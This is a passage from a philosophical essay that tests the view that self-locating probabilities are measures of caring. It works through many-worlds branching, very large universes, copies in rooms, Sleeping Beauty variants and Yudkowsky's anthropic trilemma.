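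Kent acknowledges that you could describe the intense feelings as a change in utility and leave the weights equal. The same exchange made Ravi and Tom bet alike, and you can always make it with weights of concern. But it doesn't change how many people have 65 zeros on their tapes.

He also admits that it's hard to define the chance of finding yourself in a particular simulation. Someone who accepts self-locating credences can define it as your credence that you are in that simulation.

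### After the split

Suppose Alice has made her measurement but hasn't looked at the result. The split has already happened, so she is on one branch or the other and doesn't know which. Greaves agrees that this is real uncertainty. The physicist Lev Vaidman, and later Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, have used it to make sense of probability in many worlds.

If Alice's credence that she is on the "up" branch matches the branch's weight, it is 0.8 given the first theory and 0.5 given the second. Seeing "up" then raises her confidence in the first theory from 0.5 to about 0.62. The arithmetic is the same as with quasi-credences, but the justification is more familiar. "Up" supports the first theory because she had more reason to expect it if that theory was true.

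She still needs a reason to match her credence to the weight. The two Alices live in the same world and feel exactly alike, so Elga's rule seems to require a credence of 1/2 in each branch under both theories. She would then learn nothing from seeing "up". She could object that Elga's rule needs a definite number of Alices and that, as Greaves argues, there isn't one. That would remove one obstacle to the Born rule, but it wouldn't show that squared amplitudes are the right credences.

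When Alice sees "up", she also stops taking the "down" branch into account. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) objects that we can't justify this the way we justify ignoring possibilities that didn't come true, because the other branches are still physically real. This is a serious problem if the weights measure concern, since seeing "up" gives Alice no reason to stop caring about the Alice who saw "down". It's less serious if the weights are self-locating credences, because a copy who reads "room 3" on his door can rule out being in room 7 without supposing that room 7 has vanished.

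Greaves's case for concern applies only before the split. She replaces uncertainty with caring because, at that point, there is no fact that Alice doesn't know. A copy in room A or room B is like Alice after the split, because he is already one of the two people and doesn't know which. By Greaves's own test he can be uncertain, so you could accept everything she says about branching and still hold that the copy's 1/2 is a belief.

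You might connect the two stages by arguing backwards. If a way of betting will be rational for Alice after the split, and she will learn nothing relevant in the meantime, she should adopt it beforehand. Greaves accepts this argument but thinks it hides the real reason for the earlier choice. On her view, you sign the form because you care more about the successor who will get the chocolate, although both successors will briefly be unsure who they are. Even if she is right about the form, concern for successors explains a choice about the future and doesn't answer the copy's question, which is about the present.

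### Very large universes

Some cosmological theories predict a universe so big that people somewhere in it make almost every possible observation. Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) point out in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that such a theory gives probabilities only for the state of the whole universe, which they call third-person probabilities. To test it, you need first-person probabilities, which are about what you yourself will observe.

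To see why the difference matters, suppose that identical laboratories throughout the universe each run an experiment once. Under theory A, each laboratory has a 99% chance of getting a high reading. Under theory B, each has a 1% chance. The two theories start out equally likely, and your reading is high. If you update only on the third-person fact that at least one laboratory got a high reading, the strength of your evidence depends on how many laboratories there are:

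| Number of laboratories | Chance of at least one high reading under A | Chance under B | Odds of A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 99 to 1 |
| 10 | almost 1 | 0.096 | 10.5 to 1 |
| 100 | almost 1 | 0.634 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | 0.99996 | 1.00004 to 1 |

With a thousand laboratories, your reading is almost no evidence either way. Yet most scientists would say the odds should be 99 to 1 in every row, because a high reading in *this* laboratory is 99 times as likely under A.

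Azhar and colleagues defend that answer with a Principle of Self-Locating Indifference. Under this principle, you should make predictions as if you were chosen at random from all the observers in your subjective state, meaning those who believe exactly what you do about themselves and their surroundings. (They count one observer at two different instants as two observers.) If a theory allows several possible universes, they multiply the probability of each one by the number of such observers in it, as SIA does.

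They find the principle intuitively reasonable, and argue that if the theory is true, following the principle maximises the expected fraction of observers who predict correctly. They think it would be essentially impossible to rule out any theory by observation without some assumption that we are typical. James Hartle and Mark Srednicki disagree, and treat typicality as just one of several assumptions we could make about ourselves and test.

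Someone who holds the caring view can bet as Azhar and colleagues would. Suppose there are a thousand laboratories with one person in each, and she cares equally about all thousand people. If everyone bets on A whenever the reading is high, about 990 people will win their bets if A is true, and about 10 will lose theirs if B is true. So she should be willing to bet on A at odds of up to 99 to 1, even though she still considers the two theories equally likely.

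But if a colleague asks her which theory is true, she has two possible answers. She can say that they are still equally likely and that the reading only affects how she should bet, but then she can learn hardly anything about a very large universe by observing it. Or she can say that her credence in A is now 99%, because that is the implied probability, but then her conclusion depends on whom she cares about. Suppose she feels especially sorry for the ten people who would get a misleading high reading if B were true, and cares about each of them 99 times as much as about anyone else. Those ten then count for as much as 990 people with a weight of 1, so her credence in A goes back to 1/2 and her reading supports neither theory.

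The first answer is especially awkward for someone who applies the caring view only to the split between copies. She wanted to keep her ordinary beliefs about the world and treat only the question of which copy she is as a matter of caring. That works when there is one laboratory, because a high reading is then strong evidence about the world. With a thousand laboratories, she can learn about the world from the reading only if she takes into account that it is *her* reading. If our universe is very large, the same is true of nearly everything physicists have measured, including the observations that led them to take theories of a very large universe seriously.

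People who extend the caring view to every probability, as Matolcsi does, can accept the second answer, because they don't claim that data make a theory likely in the ordinary sense. Anyone else could try requiring equal weights for questions about evidence. But then the weights would have to stay equal even for someone who cared far more about some observers than others, and the natural reason to keep them equal is that, for all she knows, she could be any of those observers.

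## Uncertainty and concern as two different attitudes

A scientist who weights all observers equally because she could be any of them is treating her uncertainty as a reason for her concern. That makes sense only if the two are different. According to the caring view, they are one attitude, so separating them should be as impossible as separating water from H₂O.

### A copy who cares about neither

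Nadia cares about nothing except saving a certain forest. Researchers copy her and put the copies in rooms A and B. She doesn't care what happens to either copy, including the one she is, but she can still wonder which room she is in. Her caring weights can't represent this uncertainty because both are zero, and no scaling can make them add up to one, as probabilities must.

Armstrong describes a Beauty rather like Nadia. This Beauty is devoted to a single cause, such as making more paperclips or awaiting the Messiah, and cares much less about her own life and pleasure. She bets like a Beauty who adds up the welfare of her awakenings, because on tails the cause receives her winnings twice. A defender of the caring view can therefore say that Nadia's weights measure how much a pound matters when a particular copy wins it. A pound won in A saves as many trees as a pound won in B, so the weights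 are 1/2 and 1/2.

This gives sensible odds, but it no longer measures concern for a copy. Suppose the copy in room A can send her winnings to the forest and the copy in B can't. Then nothing that happens in B matters to Nadia, so all the weight goes to A and she should bet as if she were certain to be there, even though she has no reason to be certain of seeing an A on her door.

The defender might say instead that Nadia's credence is the weight she would give each copy if she did care about them. But she could come to care in many ways, such as growing fond of the copy in A because A is closer to the forest. Presumably the defender means that she would want good things for herself, whichever copy she is. She would then weight each copy by how likely she was to be that copy, so the reply relies on the credence it was meant to explain. Calling her curiosity a kind of concern doesn't help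 either, since she could stop being curious and still have no idea which room she was in.

### Equal concern, different evidence

When a copy reads "room A" on his door and still cares about the man in B, the defender can reply as she did about the hundred numbered rooms, by counting only the people who have the copy's present evidence. This reply is formally consistent, but it makes the probabilities depend more on evidence and less on concern, and in some cases they depend on evidence alone.

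Suppose the researchers put a green card in one room and a red card in the other, using a ten-sided die to give the green card an 80% chance of going in room A. Both copies know this, and each cares equally about himself and the other. The copy who finds a green card should be 80% sure that he is in room A, and the copy who finds a red card should be 20% sure. Halfers and thirders can agree on these figures, because exactly one copy sees each colour however the die lands.

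These two men care about the same people to the same degree. They also agree about the world, since both think there is an 80% chance that the green card is in room A. But one expects to find an A on his door and the other expects a B.

The formula for implied probabilities produces the right numbers. For the man with the green card, the person in A counts for 0.8 × ½ = 0.4 and the person in B for 0.2 × ½ = 0.1, which scale up to 0.8 and 0.2. But concern enters both products as the same ½ and cancels out. The four-to-one ratio comes from the die, and the colour of the card determines which room it favours. Someone who holds the global caring view can reply that the 0.8 also measures concern, namely how much the men care about worlds where the green card is in A. But both men give those worlds the same weight, so she can explain the difference between their credences only by what each has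 seen. She therefore has to give up the claim that a credence is only a measure of concern.

### What has to match the world

Philosophers often explain the difference between beliefs and desires by their direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard illustration in 1957. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the detective's notes both say butter but the man buys margarine, the man's mistake is in what he bought, and changing the list wouldn't correct it. The detective's mistake is in his notes, so he should change them. A belief is like the detective's notes, and a desire is like the shopping list.

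A copy who expected to be in room A and finds himself in room B has to correct his expectation. But if he wanted the man in room A to be warm and learns that the heater there has broken, he can go on wanting that, since the broken heater doesn't show that he was wrong to want it. Caring about someone isn't quite the same as wanting a particular thing, since you can care about a man without having any plans for him. But caring leads to wants, and learning that they are unmet doesn't make them mistaken.

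(A credence of 1/2 can't match the letter on the door exactly, but it can be nearer to the truth or further from it, which is what the Brier score measures.)

A defender of the caring view could answer that a self-locating credence has both directions of fit. It should respond to the letter on the door, and it also guides how much a copy does for the person in each room. Some philosophers make a similar claim about moral judgments, which seem both to describe an act and to move people to do it. A common objection is that a severely depressed person can keep the judgment and lose the motivation, which suggests that the two are separate states. The caring view faces the same difficulty with the men with the cards, because what they expect to see on the door changes while their concern for each other does not.

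### "I am the one in room A"

John Perry's paper about the trail of sugar has another example, in which the desire clearly stays the same. A professor wants to be on time for a meeting that he knows starts at noon. At noon he is still sitting in his office, then he suddenly gets up and goes. He still has the same desire and still believes that the meeting starts at noon, but he has now come to believe that it starts *now*. Perry called words like "now" and "I" essential indexicals, because the explanation stops working if you replace them with a name or a description.

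Suppose a pipe has burst. The copy in room A can save both rooms by closing his tap, but if the copy in room B closes his, the flood will get worse. Each copy knows this and cares equally about both of them. Both sit still, because neither knows which room he is in. Then one finds a laundry label on his sheet marked "Room A", and he gets up and closes the tap. He moves because he has learned that he is the one in room A. He cares no more about the person in A than before, and he has learned nothing new about where the taps are or what they do.

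The defender's answer so far has been that even a simple machine could follow the rule "close the tap if you see an A". That rule covers only one clue and one action. The man who has read the label will also answer the phone with "room A" and, if he knows that A overlooks the courtyard, expect to see it when he opens the blind. He would do the same if he had worked out his location from the sound of the lift. You could write a separate rule for every combination of clue and action, but together they would describe what a person would do if he thought he was in room A, and it's much simpler to say that he thinks so.

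She could concede that certainty is a belief and keep the caring view for probabilities between 0% and 100%. The man would then have a real belief once he had read the label, but before that he would only have been dividing his concern. This is hard to reconcile with the cards, because someone who goes from 50% to 80% when he sees a green card, and from 80% to 100% when he reads a label, seems to become surer of the same thing at each step. The compromise implies that the last step instead replaces his concern with a belief.

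David Lewis's account of self-locating belief covers desires as well. Lewis would say that when Perry realises he is making a mess, Perry ascribes to himself the property of making a mess. Similarly, someone who wants to be warm wants to have the property of being warm. Philosophers call attitudes like these *de se*, from the Latin for "about oneself". Belief and concern can therefore have the same kind of object, but two attitudes with the same object can still differ. Suppose the researchers are about to give the person in room A a painful injection. A selfish copy wants very much to be in room B, but is only half sure that he is.

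So he hopes that he is in B. Hope involves both concern and uncertainty, because he wouldn't hope to be in B if he didn't mind which room he was in, or if he already knew. A copy who cares equally about both copies has nothing to hope for, since one of them will get the injection either way. The caring view gives this copy and the hopeful one the same weights, 1/2 for A and 1/2 for B, so it can't explain why only one of them hopes to be in B.

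### Curiosity and surprise

Carlsmith distinguishes believing that a dog exists from loving it. He also appeals to curiosity. When he wonders whether the universe contains a huge number of copies of him, he seems to be asking what kind of world he lives in, not in which worlds his choices would have the highest stakes or what he would have committed himself to before he knew anything about himself. He grants that those other questions may matter too. He adds that you often can't decide how to bet until you have some picture of what is true.

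Matolcsi disagrees, saying in *Probabilities are not the right concept* that anticipating an event is nothing more than thinking about its consequences. That is useful if the event happens and a waste of time if it doesn't, so anticipating something means betting some of your time on it. Surprise is losing that bet and finding yourself in a situation you didn't plan for.

People do prepare for what they expect, but how long they should spend preparing for an outcome depends on the stakes as well as the probability. Suppose a copy has an hour before his door opens, and he is 90% sure that he is in room B. If he is in B, he will have to give a short talk to a few friends. If he is in A, he will have to give it to a packed hall, and preparation matters nine times as much. Suppose also that each doubling of the time he spends on one version of the talk improves it by the same amount. He should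 then divide the hour in proportion to probability times stakes, which is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for A and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for B, so he should spend half an hour on each. If preparation time measured anticipation, he would anticipate the two rooms equally, yet he would be far more surprised to find himself in A.

If the stakes were equal, the same rule would have him spend 54 minutes on B and 6 on A, which matches his credences. But if every extra minute did as much good as the last, he should spend the whole hour on B, and that wouldn't make him certain that he was there. Similarly, a family that practises a fire drill every month can still be surprised by a fire.

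Matolcsi could choose the terms of the bet more carefully, as he does when he replaces money with happy planets. But then surprise would mean losing a bet you would have made under special conditions, rather than the one you actually made with your time. We would have to choose those conditions so that your bets followed your expectations.

It's even harder to treat idle curiosity as a bet. Years after the experiment, when the researchers have destroyed their records and the building, a copy might still wonder which room he woke up in. None of his plans depend on the answer, and wondering may be a waste of time, but his question is still about where he was.

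### Expecting to win the lottery

Yudkowsky (2009) considers what you should expect before being copied. In *The Anthropic Trilemma*, he imagines a person who runs as a computer program and buys a ticket in a quantum lottery, where every ticket wins on some branch of reality. The program pauses just before the draw. If the ticket wins, the computer makes a trillion copies of the person, lets them enjoy the news for ten seconds, and then merges them into one. If the ticket loses, the person wakes up without being copied.

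The odds against winning are a billion to one. But if a trillion copies count for a trillion times as much experience, winning outweighs losing by about a thousand to one. It seems he should be 99.9% sure that he will next see the words "You won!"

Yudkowsky doesn't like any of the ways out. You could accept the result, but then you would have a sort of psychic power to steer yourself into the futures you prefer. Bostrom suggested to him that you should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. But anyone who has won after five seconds will still have won after fifteen, so the probability of having won can't fall from 99.9% to one in a billion. You could also say that extra copies add no extra experience. Yudkowsky thinks this causes trouble in a universe large enough to contain at least one copy of everything, including brains that form by chance. It also may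 not stop the trick, because each copy could see something slightly different and forget it before they merged.

Or you could deny that there is any sense in which you will be yourself in five seconds' time, rather than Britney Spears. He can't bring himself to accept this either. He doubts that a selfish person could jump off a cliff without fear on the grounds that somebody else would hit the ground. (Quantum branching seems to avoid the problem, since splitting and merging leave the total weight unchanged, but he doesn't see how a similar rule would work for copies of a program.)

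The caring view seems to offer an easy escape, because you could say there is no fact about what you will see and you only have to decide how much each later person matters. In *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*, Armstrong (2011) works out what he anticipates from what he would trade. He counts his own welfare if he is still alive, and the average welfare of the remaining copies if he isn't. He wouldn't give up a chocolate bar now so that one of the winning copies could have two, because those two bars would be worth only two parts in a million trillion to him. If you average this way, a trillion happy winners count for no more than one, and the trick doesn't help you. If you add up the copies' welfare instead, the winners count a thousand times as much as the loser.

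If anthropic probability only measured how much you care about each copy, you could make yourself expect to win the lottery by switching from averaging across copies to adding them up, or by caring only about the winners. Yudkowsky imagined resolving to care only about future versions of himself who win, then waking up the next day to find that he had lost and wondering what went wrong. He thought there must be some rule about what he sees next that doesn't depend on what he cares about.

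One reader replied that nobody can choose whom to care about in this way, because evolution has made you care about whoever is causally connected to you in the right way. If there were nothing more to your future than that connection, the reader argued, your experience would be exactly the same. This may explain why the resolution would fail, but it leaves open what to expect if it succeeded. Another commenter imagined that a superintelligence had rewritten his preferences to give far more weight to versions of himself who won each day's draw. He thought every draw would be a nasty surprise.

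Armstrong proposes defining your future selves as the people you can strongly influence and strongly care about, although he accepts that this definition is incomplete and might, for example, include your children. In his paper on anthropic decision theory, he likewise says that we should derive a useful concept of identity from people's preferences, not the other way round. On that approach, someone who managed to care only about winners would have no future selves who lost. This changes what we call the man who wakes up with a losing ticket, but he would still remember buying it and expecting to win.

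The caring view is more plausible here than in the two-room case. Someone about to be copied is like Greaves's Alice before the split, so his anticipation may not be a belief about anything.

In the discussion under *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Dai connected anticipation with self-locating credence. If you are about to find out where you already are, your expectation of seeing an A should equal your credence that you are in room A. UDT uses neither number, and Dai thinks anticipation is an adaptation that will start to mislead us once people can copy and merge minds. He suggested that an agent might make its decisions by UDT and run a separate computation to produce the feeling of anticipation. The feeling would then play no part in the agent's choices.

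He also saw that people can't simply switch to UDT, because many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour, but you can first make copies of yourself who will go free. If you make ninety-nine, a hundred people will remember being you, and it seems only 1% likely that you will be the one who suffers. But the torturer still has one victim, who suffers as much as before. Someone who cares equally about all hundred and adds up their pain gains nothing from the copies. If the copies reassure you, it is because the victim will probably be someone else. On the caring view, they would have to reassure you by making you care less about the victim, which is an odd source of comfort if you were worried about him.

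### Caring about yourself

The caring view explains a copy's credence of 1/2 that he is in room A by how much he cares about the person in that room. But if you ask a selfish copy why he cares about that person at all, he will say that he might be that person, which makes the explanation look circular.

The defender could say that a copy simply gives half his concern to each person, for no further reason. But then he isn't selfish. Suppose the researchers tell him that he is in A and let him choose between one unit of pleasure for himself and two units for the man in B. Someone who gives half his concern to each man will choose the two units, while a selfish man will take the one, even though both had the same weights before they learned where they were.

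Armstrong tries to work out what selfish copies should do without assigning probabilities to which copy each one is. He points out that their preferences are the same only when stated with pronouns like "me" and "my". Two nationalists can both believe in "my country, right or wrong" and end up on opposite sides of a war. Similarly, two copies can both think "everything to me!" and disagree about which outcome is better.

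He takes the version of Sleeping Beauty with no Sunday and names the possible people. If the coin lands tails, the machine creates both Beauty and Snow White. If it lands heads, the machine creates only one of them, with equal probability. Whoever exists can buy a coupon for *x* pounds that pays £1 on tails. The coupon's value to a selfish Beauty depends on whom she counts as herself. If she is "physically selfish", she cares only about Beauty. If she is "psychologically selfish", she also counts Snow White as herself when only Snow White exists, because the two are psychologically identical.

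| Outcome | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| **Expected value** | | ½ − ¾*x* | ½ − *x* |
| **Break-even price** | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A physically selfish Beauty bets at the thirder's odds, and a psychologically selfish Beauty bets at the halfer's odds. Armstrong supports these odds with the principle that agents should decide alike if they face the same linked choices with the same payoffs. The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same payoffs as one who averages payoffs over copies, and the physically selfish Beauty has half the expected payoff of one who adds them. He concludes that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since agents who could change what they counted as themselves would have a motive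 to do so.

When one of these women wakes up, she doesn't know whether she is Beauty or Snow White. This doesn't matter, because Snow White's table is a mirror image of Beauty's and gives the same prices. But the same kind of uncertainty does matter for the copies in rooms A and B, who have to choose which room to heat. A selfish copy wants the heat in his own room, but he doesn't know which room that is. He therefore needs either a credence about where he is or an agreement with the other copy about how much each one's comfort should count.

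In a footnote, Armstrong suggests a way to build selfishness out of attitudes to both copies. He describes the psychologically selfish Beauty as an even mixture of one who adds up the copies' gains and one whose copies work against each other on tails. If *u* is what you get and *v* is what the other copy gets, the mixture is

½(*u* + *v*) + ½(*u* − *v*) = *u*.

This is a neat result, but it doesn't remove the circularity, because you have to know which copy is you to know which gain has the minus sign.

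Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* asks how anyone can be selfish, since we aren't born with descriptions of ourselves in our brains. He considers three designs for a selfish agent. The first cares about its own perceptions, such as the pleasure it feels. The second has fixed values that include a detailed description of itself. The third starts out caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing.

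The last of these designs suits the caring view very well. Two such agents in rooms A and B would care equally about each other as long as the rooms looked the same. If one of them then read an A on his door, he would stop caring about the other. His concern would follow the same rule as a credence, and the design doesn't require him to know who he is first. But until he reads the letter, he isn't selfish towards the other copy, so he has no reason to hope that the other one gets the injection. And when he does read it, his discovery that he is in A explains why he stops caring about the man in B.

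Dai also points out that this agent would want to redesign itself before the copying, because its successors would refuse to make sacrifices for each other. A person might decide that letting observations change his values was a mistake and try to return to his earlier values. Dai notes that if he went all the way back, he would no longer be selfish.

A built-in description of whom to care about doesn't make each copy care only about himself. If the description fits both copies, each will care about both. If it is "the person in room A", the copy in room B will care only about the copy in room A.

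The agent who cares about his own perceptions would also want to change himself before the copying, for the same reason, but he avoids the circle. A reader of Dai's post observed that something can point to itself without a description, just as a position in a file refers to whatever is stored there on the computer that holds the file. A selfish copy can want *this* pain to stop without any idea which room he is in, so he can care about himself without first knowing who he is. But that doesn't tell him how much to care about the person in A and how much about the person in B. To choose between the heaters, he still has to judge how likely it is that he is in A.
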